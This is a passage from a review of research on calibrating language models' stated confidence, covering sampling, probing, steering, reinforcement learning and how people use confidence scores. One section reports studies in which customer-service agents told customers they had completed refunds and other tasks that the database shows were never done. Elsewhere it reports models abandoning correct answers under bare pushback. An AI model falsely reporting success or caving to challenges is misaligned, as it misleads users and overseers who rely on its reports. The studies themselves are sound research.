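The weight $u(c)$ is smaller when other rivals imply the same claim, so if Antarctica appears twice under different names, each version counts about half. The weight $d(c)$ is near zero when a supposed rival does not contradict the chosen answer. Both weights come from a small separate model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Taking the maximum with 1 means the method never raises a score, because a total below 100% may mean that the right answer is missing from the list.

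The full method, DINCO, averages this normalized score with the agreement rate. In the desert example, an agreement rate of 80% would bring the final score to about 59%. Combining the two makes sense because judging answers can give a different result from generating them, so it doesn't just repeat the first answer. The answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate was also the one it rated most likely to be true for only 592 of the 1,000 trivia questions.

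Each cell in the table gives ECE and then AUROC. The first four models answered ordinary trivia (TriviaQA), and the last two answered harder factual questions (SimpleQA). The agreement column uses ten samples, and the combined score uses five samples and five rivals.

| Model | Own judgment | Normalized | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
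| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.218 / 0.791 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.121 / 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

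Normalizing improved both measures on all six models, so it did more than lower the scores. Combining the normalized score with agreement among samples improved discrimination further. On Qwen3-8B, the combined method with ten calls was better than agreement among 100 samples, so more sampling alone would not have had the same effect. The combined method used 32% more computation than ten samples, because the model has to write and judge each rival answer.

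These results rely on token probabilities. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for percentages instead, the combined score still had a lower ECE than agreement (0.161 and 0.079), but its AUROC fell to 0.605 and 0.697, below the 0.750 and 0.748 for agreement alone. A user who sees only the text would therefore get scores closer to the model's actual accuracy from the combined method, but would find fewer of the errors than with agreement alone.

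The method also depends on the model being unsure. If it has wrongly learned that the Sahara is the largest desert, it may give the Sahara 95% and Antarctica 2%, and dividing by the total barely changes either number.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

A bare challenge gives the model no rival answer and no evidence. In the early FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues (2023) found that "Are you sure?" often made models change their answers and that accuracy often fell. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) ran a similar test on newer models and counted changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. They asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, each with a single correct answer. After each answer, they tried three follow-ups in separate conversations: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!", and a request for a confidence rating from 1 to 100.

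| Model | Right at first | Lost / corrected, "Are you sure?" | Lost / corrected, "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

"Lost" counts right answers that became wrong, and "corrected" counts wrong answers that became right. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its right answers, and its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 33.5%. That question had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model lost 71% of its right answers when told that it was wrong. Only Gemini 3 Pro came close to the ideal of correcting errors without losing right answers, though it lost slightly more answers than it corrected after "You are wrong!"

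Both challenges followed every answer, right or wrong, so they contained no information about which answers needed changing. A model that treats them as evidence will change right answers too. The size of the effect is harder to judge for models that changed few answers, because the experiment has no neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer. A model that samples its replies would sometimes change its answer after a neutral follow-up too.

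The published "certainty robustness score" is less informative than the counts. It gives one point for a right answer before the challenge and another for a right answer after it, so it equals the average of the two accuracies. A model with high initial accuracy therefore has an advantage regardless of how it responds to the challenge.

The confidence score has a more serious flaw. A model that states confidence $x$ gains $x$ points if it is right and loses $x$ if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is $q$, its expected score is

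$$qx - (1-q)x = (2q-1)\,x ,$$

which is highest at $x = 100$ whenever $q$ is above one half. Unlike the Brier score, this rule rewards overconfidence. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13,795, and Saadat and Nemzer interpret this as good calibration. But a program that attached 100 to each of Gemini's answers would have scored $(169 - 31) \times 100 = 13{,}800$.

GPT-5.2 scored 8,543 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7,876. If they had stated the same confidence every time, they could have scored at most 6,600 and 6,200 respectively, so both must have given their right answers higher confidence on average than their wrong ones. They still abandoned many right answers when challenged. The models were asked for their confidence in a separate conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether the challenge also changed their stated confidence.

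### Debating an opponent

A debate at least gives each model arguments for the other side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates on six policy motions among ten models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one it privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100.

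The design makes it possible to measure overconfidence without knowing who won. Every debate has one winner and one loser, so the average chance of winning across both sides must be 50%. The models' average stated confidence of winning was 72.9% after the opening, 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% at the end. The gap above 50% grew from 23 to 33 points as the models read more opposing arguments.

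| Condition | After opening | After final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A model against its own copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| The same, told that its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Told to consider how it could lose | 67.0% | 70.1% |

Superior ability can't explain the models' rising confidence in debates between copies of the same model. When the prompt stated the correct probability, the models started at 50% on average but still became more confident as the debate went on. By comparison, an earlier study of college debaters found an average estimate of 65%, with much more variation among individuals.

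In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished with 75% or more confidence that they would win. Each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so each might reasonably have thought its own speech was decisive. The unseen speech can't explain the high average confidence, however, because a calibrated model would allow for a strong reply that it had not yet read.

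Telling models to consider losing reduced the rise in confidence from about 10 points to 3, as the elicitation view predicts. It is unclear whether this helped models tell winning positions from losing ones, because Prasad and Nguyen had AI judges decide the results, and the judges sometimes reached different verdicts on the same debate. Winning a debate is also different from being right, so these numbers measure how opposition affects confidence, not how well a debate would check a fact.

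### Agents that judge their own work

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by reading and editing files. Its finished work gives a checker much more to examine than a short answer does. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether this extra material helps, using 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Three models wrote patches (sets of changes to the code), and a new agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. This second agent could read the code but not run it.

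| Model | Patches that worked | Mean estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures at least as well as those made after reading the patch. The differences are within the margin of error, but reading the finished patch clearly did not bring a large improvement. In one task, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure which technical setting the browser required. After seeing a plausible patch, a reviewer built on the same model estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

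A model's preference for its own work is not the main cause of this overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and ratings were overconfident for every combination of rater and patch author. Models are also overconfident before they produce any work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success on 1,140 short coding tasks before attempting them.

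Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate. In one case, the patch was a one-line fix for a missing library identifier, and it failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer found that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. On average, the new prompt reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but it more than doubled the cost per task.

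To find out whether this was only a caution effect, the researchers compared the drop in confidence for working and failed patches.

| Model | Drop for working patches | Drop for failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the prompt simply lowered every estimate, and recalibrating the ordinary reviews gave a far lower ECE (0.01). For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more when the patch was bad, as it should if the search was finding real faults. With only 100 tasks, neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09, respectively), so this is promising but inconclusive evidence for giving the checker a specific job.

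Doubt during the work was less useful. Claude's mean estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more in the runs that eventually succeeded. Models may be better at recognizing hard tasks than bad attempts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, reports a similar split even after training an agent's confidence on real outcomes. The agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

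### Self-verification against external checks

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much an external check could add to these reviews. Across the three models, 28% of the patches worked. Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of working. Even if they had rated every working patch that highly, only 35% of the patches with such a rating would have worked. The bug-finding prompt lowered the share of failed patches rated that highly to 45%, which raises this upper limit to 46%. By comparison, if a set of tests passed every working patch and 20% of the failed ones, 66% of the patches that passed would work.

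*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares what agents report with what they did in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents include models such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. An agent might tell a customer that it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no such refund. Advani calls this false success.

| Service | Failed conversations | Agent claimed success | Agent admitted failure |
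|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% |

The remaining failures were ambiguous. False claims of success were rare in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. This is consistent with an external check discouraging or correcting such claims, but telecom was the only service where the customer had this access, and its tasks differ in other ways, so the low rate may have another cause.

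Five judge models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were poor at separating false successes from real ones by reading the conversation. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 under any prompt, even when given the full specification of what the agent should have done. The judges gave much higher scores to conversations in which the agent's wording suggested it had completed the task, whether or not it had.

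A simple classifier trained on word and word-pair frequencies in conversations with known outcomes reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the record contained useful evidence that the judges had failed to use. This counts against the argument that a second look fails only because it has no new information, and it fits the readout view's emphasis on training. It also shows that giving a model outside information, such as the specification, does not guarantee that the model will use it. A program that looks up the refund in the database avoids this problem because its result does not depend on how convincingly the agent wrote.

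## Whether training succeeds where prompting fails

A prompt can fail to improve stated confidence because the model has no information about whether its answer is right, or because it has that information but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. Training should help more in the second case, because it can make the stated confidence depend more on that information.

Prompting seems to leave only a weak link between how firmly a model words its answers and how confident it is. *MetaFaith* (2025) compares the two, measuring confidence separately from the wording. Telling models to express uncertainty improved the match, and the exact phrasing of the instruction hardly mattered. But even with the best prompt for each set of questions, the correlation was weak.

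### Information that the stated number leaves out

In the small open model Gemma 3 4B, activations predict whether an answer is correct much better than stated confidence does. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli asked the model 1,000 trivia questions. It answered 57.2% correctly but stated close to the maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, so the AUROC of its stated confidence was only 0.554. A simple classifier using the model's activations reached 0.805 on the same questions, and 0.837 when it used a middle layer.

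The activations therefore differ between right and wrong answers in ways the stated number mostly doesn't reflect. However, Cacioli fitted the classifier on 2,000 other questions with known answers, so it may have partly learned which kinds of question Gemma tends to get wrong. Gemma itself also may not use those differences as a sign of doubt.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, by Miao and Ungar, examines how accuracy and stated confidence relate inside three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Miao and Ungar fitted one set of weights, $w_a$, to predict accuracy from a model's activations, and another, $w_c$, to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score from $w_a$ had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model solved a question over 50 attempts. $w_a$ and $w_c$ are the nearly perpendicular directions described earlier. The cosine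 of the angle between them was below 0.04 in every layer.

This is weaker evidence of separation than it sounds. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles. And the two scores can still rise and fall together, because their covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w_a^\top h,\; w_c^\top h) = w_a^\top \Sigma\, w_c ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. This can be large even when $w_a^\top w_c = 0$. The angle shows that the model does not simply read its confidence off the accuracy direction, but it cannot show that the stated number is uninformative.

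Miao and Ungar turned the accuracy signal into a recalibrated estimate of the chance of success, then pushed the activations along the confidence direction to make the stated number match the estimate. On maths problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. The stated number was accurate because the estimate was accurate, so a developer could have shown users the estimate directly. Like P(IK), the estimate applies to the question as a whole.

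Miao and Ungar also report a worse result when the model is asked for a solution and a confidence together. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were slightly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning, but their joint prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, so the result may not apply to a model that reasons first. Podolak and Verma found that reasoning before stating a confidence made DeepSeek-R1's confidence more informative.

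### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of a model that produce high confidence ratings. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which first answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. They measured the tendency towards high ratings using the raw scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. They subtracted the average score of six low numbers, such as 10 and 20, from the average score of six high numbers, such as 80 and 90.

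They then took questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the right one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. For the main analysis, they kept only the cases where this made the model much less confident. For each connection inside the model, they multiplied the change in its signal by that signal's effect on the model's tendency to state high numbers. They added up these products to rank the components by how much they contribute to the inflated confidence.

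The highest-ranked components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same for all three sets of questions. About 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections reproduced at least 70% of the effect on their own. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the pull towards high numbers.

To lower the stated confidence, Zhao and colleagues subtracted an "overconfidence direction" from the activations of the top ten components. The table shows their best results for Qwen2.5-3B. The last column gives the Brier score, $q(1-q)$, for assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy $q$.

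| Questions | Right | ECE, before → after | Brier, before → after | Brier, same number every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | about 17% | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.430 → 0.130 | 0.14 |
| NQOpen (facts) | 20% | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.485 → 0.159 | 0.16 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 62.5% | 0.281 → 0.188 | 0.310 → 0.263 | 0.23 |

Both measures improved on every set, but the altered model was only slightly better than the constant number on PopQA, level with it on NQOpen and worse on MMLU. Most of the gain must therefore have come from lowering confidence overall. Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROC, and they chose the best intervention strength using the same questions they tested it on, which inflates the results.

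A control experiment shows that these components raise confidence in whatever the model itself answered, whether or not it is true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, Qwen answered "architect" instead of the correct answer, "politician". Across the selected questions, replacing the model's answer with the right one lowered the pull towards high numbers by 8.5 points. Replacing it with a plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", lowered the pull by 7.7 points, and an absurd answer, such as "board game", lowered it by 8.7. These results fit the idea that stated confidence measures commitment to an answer.

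Something in the model may still respond to truth. When Zhao and colleagues analysed the cases where the right answer had raised confidence, they found a completely different top ten.

Altering components is also an indirect method for a user who only wants better calibration. Platt scaling, which recalibrates confidence by fitting an S-shaped curve to answers already marked right or wrong, had a lower ECE in all four comparisons, with values between 0.008 and 0.036, against 0.020 to 0.103 for the best component interventions.

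### Rewarding honest numbers

Training can permanently change how a model's stated confidence relates to its accuracy. Guo and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Their reward combines one point for a right answer with the Brier penalty. With this reward, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

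The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that stated 35.8% every time would have scored $0.358 \times 0.642 = 0.230$, so the trained model must have given right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, in addition to lowering its stated confidence to the right level.

The next table compares this training with simpler methods on five sets of factual questions. Temperature scaling is recalibration with a single adjustable setting.

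| Method | Right | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for confidence | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Temperature scaling adapted to each input | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Supervised training, continuous targets | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Supervised training, four confidence levels | 22.4% | 0.204 | 8.6% |
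| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Prompting the model to verify its own answers removed many confident errors but barely improved ECE. Reinforcement learning had the best result in every column, though its advantage over recalibration may be smaller than it looks. In three of Zhao and colleagues' four comparisons, temperature scaling left an ECE between 0.245 and 0.304, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.036 or less. A stronger recalibration rule might have come close to the trained model's ECE here too, but it could not have improved the ranking of the answers.

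The training also seems to have used information already in the model. Guo and colleagues measured the geometric similarity between the model's activations before and after training, and it was close to 1, which means identical, in every layer. The clearest change was in the probabilities of the digits of its stated confidence. This supports the readout view, because a model that had to learn a new way of judging its answers would probably have changed more.

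They also trained a model to write a special marker as soon as its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer cost 2 points without the marker and nothing with it. A model with chance $c$ of being right gains by writing the marker if

$$3.5c > 5c - 2(1-c), \quad\text{that is,}\quad c < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\% .$$

The trained model and a small classifier that read its activations around the marker together flagged 88.2% of the wrong answers on a development set, compared with 15.1% for the untrained model. This training changed the later layers substantially, unlike training on a final number.

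### Why reinforcement learning can stall

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per maths question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Each model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, though many of its answers were wrong.

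Suppose a model can state the values $c_1, \dots, c_K$, and states $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Let $u_i$ be the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J = \sum_j \pi_j u_j$ the average reward. If $\eta_i$ is the raw score that determines how likely $c_i$ is, then the push that training gives to it is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J) .$$

Training pushes a model only weakly towards a confidence value it rarely states, however accurate that value would be. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If it states 95% confidence in 99 of every 100 responses and 30% in the other one, the push towards 30% is about 0.004. If it stated each value half of the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. Wang and colleagues trained with eight responses per question. In this example, there is about a 92% chance that all eight would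 state 95%, and training would then have no lower value to compare it with.

They observed this problem when they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward that Guo and colleagues used. During training, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using only a few confidence values. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths set than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. The stall was only partial, since the model's average AUROC on eight maths test sets rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 after it.

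Their remedy is a round of supervised training first, in which the model imitates examples with suitable confidence levels. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave response $i$ the target

$$c_i^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,z_i ,$$

where $q$ is the share of the 50 that were right and $z_i$ is 1 if this response was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, the right ones got a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 100%, the researchers chose equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learned the confidence from all of these examples but the reasoning only from the right ones, so that it would not imitate mistakes.

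| Training of Qwen3-8B | Right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 |
| Supervised round only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 |
| Both | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 |

These are averages over the eight maths sets. The supervised round also improved ECE and AUROC for four other versions of reinforcement learning, so the benefit does not depend on one particular reward.

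### Self-checking after training on confidence labels

Supervised training can also change how a model reasons. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled ten solutions to each GSM8K school-maths problem and used the share that were correct as the confidence label. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to state that number after its answer, but did not train it on any reasoning or examples of checking.

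The trained model nevertheless began to check its work, using phrases such as "let me double-check" in about 20% of its responses, compared with under 1.5% before training. Checks were most common in responses that ended with low confidence, and responses in the lowest-confidence group were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's average. Training on stated confidence can affect the reasoning because the same parameters produce both. But the model states its confidence after checking, so low stated confidence can't have caused the checking in the same response. Difficult questions may lead to both checking and low confidence.

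After training, ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057, and AUROC rose from 0.506 to 0.813. To see whether the labels mattered, Jang and colleagues repeated the training with random ones. ECE was then roughly 0.11, about 0.05 higher than with the real labels, so random labels produced about two thirds of the improvement. Random labels can correct the overall level of confidence but carry no information about which answers are right. The rise in AUROC is therefore stronger evidence that training helped.

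### A failed attempt and its rescue

Cacioli's attempt to train Gemma 3 4B shows how easily this kind of training can go wrong. His plan, registered before he collected the results, was to have Gemma answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, then train it to state a confidence based on how many of its ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching it wrong answers, he planned to train it only on questions where its most common answer was right.

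This filter removed 893 questions, most of which Gemma had got wrong all ten times. Nearly all the remaining examples had high confidence, so Gemma had almost no examples of when to state a low number. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, which counted as a failure under the plan's rules.

Afterwards, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the confidence labels among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, close to chance, so the model had not merely learned a new format. But Gemma now used almost only two confidence levels. It gave 95% to 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% to 494, of which 22.3% were right. These levels help separate right answers from wrong ones but are poorly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.18. Recalibration could fix that by replacing them with 77% and 22%.

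Accuracy fell by more than seven points, as it had when the training included only right answers, so the wrong answers in the new examples are probably not the main cause. The later success also needs replication, because Cacioli devised the new training after seeing why the first attempt had failed. Even so, it shows that the first attempt failed largely because of the choice of examples, so that failure is not strong evidence against training in general.

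Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal. That signal counts how many answers were right, so, unlike an agreement rate, it requires the answer key. The score therefore doesn't show that repeated sampling is almost perfect.

### Whether trained calibration carries over

Training would be of limited use if it worked only on familiar questions, so the table compares results on the training subject with results on other material. The Qwen3-8B results are from the combined supervised and reinforcement training, and the Gemma results are from the rescue.

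| Model | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | Maths | 0.719 → 0.863 | 0.344 → 0.086 |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | Factual questions and general reasoning | 0.657 → 0.713 | 0.469 → 0.182 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | School maths | School maths | 0.506 → 0.813 | 0.207 → 0.057 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | School maths | Harder maths | 0.496 → 0.630 | 0.473 → 0.178 |
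| Llama 3.2 3B | School maths | Science questions | 0.539 → 0.726 | 0.225 → 0.065 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Trivia | Trivia | 0.554 → 0.774 | not reported |
| Gemma 3 4B | Trivia | Mixed exam subjects | 0.535 → 0.616 | not reported |

On new material, these models kept between 37% and 61% of the gain in AUROC, which suggests that training does more than teach a model to copy the confidence levels that suit one subject. But training does not always help. A smaller model that Jang and colleagues trained in the same way, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained almost nothing on harder maths (0.599 to 0.603). When Wang and colleagues used only the supervised round on Qwen3-8B, its AUROC on factual questions and general reasoning fell from 0.657 to 0.612, although its ECE improved. Discrimination outside maths improved only with reinforcement learning.

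Gemma's result on the exam subjects is the least certain. After training on trivia, its accuracy there appeared to jump from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is hard to believe as a gain in knowledge. The training also changed the format of its answers, and this may account for much of the jump. The version with shuffled labels can't show whether it does, because a program could read only 66 of that version's 498 answers.

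The "before" figures in the table come from a plain request for confidence. A better prompt, or using the agreement rate across several samples as the confidence score, might have produced some of the same improvement without training.

### Cost and access

Prompting and repeated sampling work with any model. Unlike them, the other methods need questions with known answers, and most of the work they require happens before the model answers new questions.

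| Method | Access needed | Known answers needed | Cost of each later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for confidence | Text only | No | A few extra tokens, or more if the prompt asks for reasoning |
| Agreement rate | Text only | No | One full response per sample |
| Recalibration | Text only | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Reading or altering activations | Inside of the model | Yes | Small for reading; steering may need a second pass |
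| Training | Parameters of the model | Yes | A few extra tokens |

The compute needed up front for training varies widely. Cacioli sampled 20,000 answers and used one GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory. Wang and colleagues used eight GPUs and had a training set of 36,915 questions. Sampling 50 responses to each would produce about 1.8 million responses before reinforcement learning. At that scale, training takes less compute overall than repeated sampling only if enough people use the model.

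Most people who use a commercial model can't see its activations or change its parameters, so they depend on its developer for this kind of improvement. The evidence for it comes mainly from small models. Jang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Cacioli all trained models with at most 8 billion parameters.

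## What people and systems can do with a stated confidence

A reader can use a stated confidence to decide whether to believe an answer, but has to understand the number and react to it sensibly. A system can use it to send the lowest-scoring answers to a person for review. This requires good discrimination, but it doesn't matter if all the scores are too high. An agent can use it to decide whether to act or to ask the user first. If the agent weighs the harm of a mistake against the inconvenience of asking, it needs good calibration as well.

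### Sending doubtful answers to a person

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. A company uses every answer that scores above 80% without checking it and sends the rest to a person. The table compares two sets of scores for the same answers.

| Scores | Used unchecked | Errors among them | Sent to a person | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
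| 90% on 600, 60% on 400 | 600 | 30 | 400 | 170 |

Of the answers the company uses unchecked, one in five is wrong with the flat score, compared with one in twenty with the score that discriminates. However, the reviewer also has to read 230 correct answers. Part of the improvement comes from checking 400 answers at all. If the company picked 400 at random, the reviewer would find about 80 errors and miss 120, so the score accounts for the other 90 errors found.

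Now suppose a caution prompt lowers every score by 5 points. Nothing changes, because the 90s become 85s and still pass. If it lowers them by 15 points, no answer passes in either row, and the reviewer has to read all 1,000. For a reduction of $d$ points and a threshold $t$,

$$p_i - d > t \iff p_i > t + d ,$$

so lowering every score equally has the same effect as raising the threshold, which the company could do without any prompt. In the bottom row, it could also lower the threshold to 65% and get its original 600 answers back. In the top row, no threshold and no reduction can separate the doubtful answers from the rest.

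The example is fairly realistic, because its AUROC is close to GPT-6 Sol's on medical questions. The score passes 71% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.78 if "pass" and "send" are the only two scores.

Calibration becomes important when the company sets the threshold from its costs. If a review costs $r$ and an unnoticed error costs $L$, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right deserves a review when

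$$(1-p)L > r, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < 1 - \frac{r}{L} .$$

If a review costs 2 dollars and an error costs 20, the threshold for skipping review is 90% confidence. Using all 1,000 answers unchecked would cost 4,000 dollars in errors. If the reviewer catches every error, reviewing all the answers would cost 2,000 dollars, and reviewing only the 400 below the threshold would cost 1,400, with 800 for the reviews and 600 for the 30 errors that go unreviewed. But the formula assumes that $p$ is a true probability. On the medical examination, GPT-6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in most of its wrong answers, so those errors would go unreviewed.

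### A test on student answers

The method works less well when discrimination is poor. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models whether a student's answer met one requirement of a marking scheme. They then calculated what share of the verdicts a school could accept unchecked while keeping errors to at most 10% of those accepted. The table shows averages for the four larger models (70 to 120 billion parameters).

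| Student answers | Verdicts right | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement of five | Accepted by stated confidence | Accepted by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chemistry answers | 74% | 0.612 | 0.563 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Short science answers | 78% | 0.639 | 0.550 | 31.0% | 0.4% |
| Short answers on circuits | 74% | 0.635 | 0.539 | 16.6% | 0.1% |

On the chemistry answers, a teacher would still have to check about 96% of the verdicts. Self-consistency did even worse, with five times as many calls. Across the seven models, all five samples agreed 89.5% of the time, so the agreement rate averaged about 97%, but about 74% of the verdicts were right. That gap accounts for nearly all of self-consistency's average ECE of 0.229, compared with 0.166 for stated confidence. Recalibration could close the gap, but no threshold can separate right from wrong verdicts among the 89.5% that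 are unanimous, because they all have the same score.

The stated numbers also clustered near the top of the scale. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues pooled them with the token probabilities, 86% of the scores were above 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore have sent very few verdicts to a teacher. The researchers recommend basing the threshold on the scores that the particular model produces.

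Good calibration does not remove this trade-off. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model with a well-calibrated score has to discard more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. A person can recover those right answers by reviewing what was discarded, but this takes work.

### How readers judge an answer

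A reader usually sees only the model's text, which is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. They saw the question and the model's explanation but no confidence score. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

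Scores based on the models' token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in those probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at spotting errors. Participants' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

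In a second experiment, the explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence regardless of the model's actual score. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the score. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

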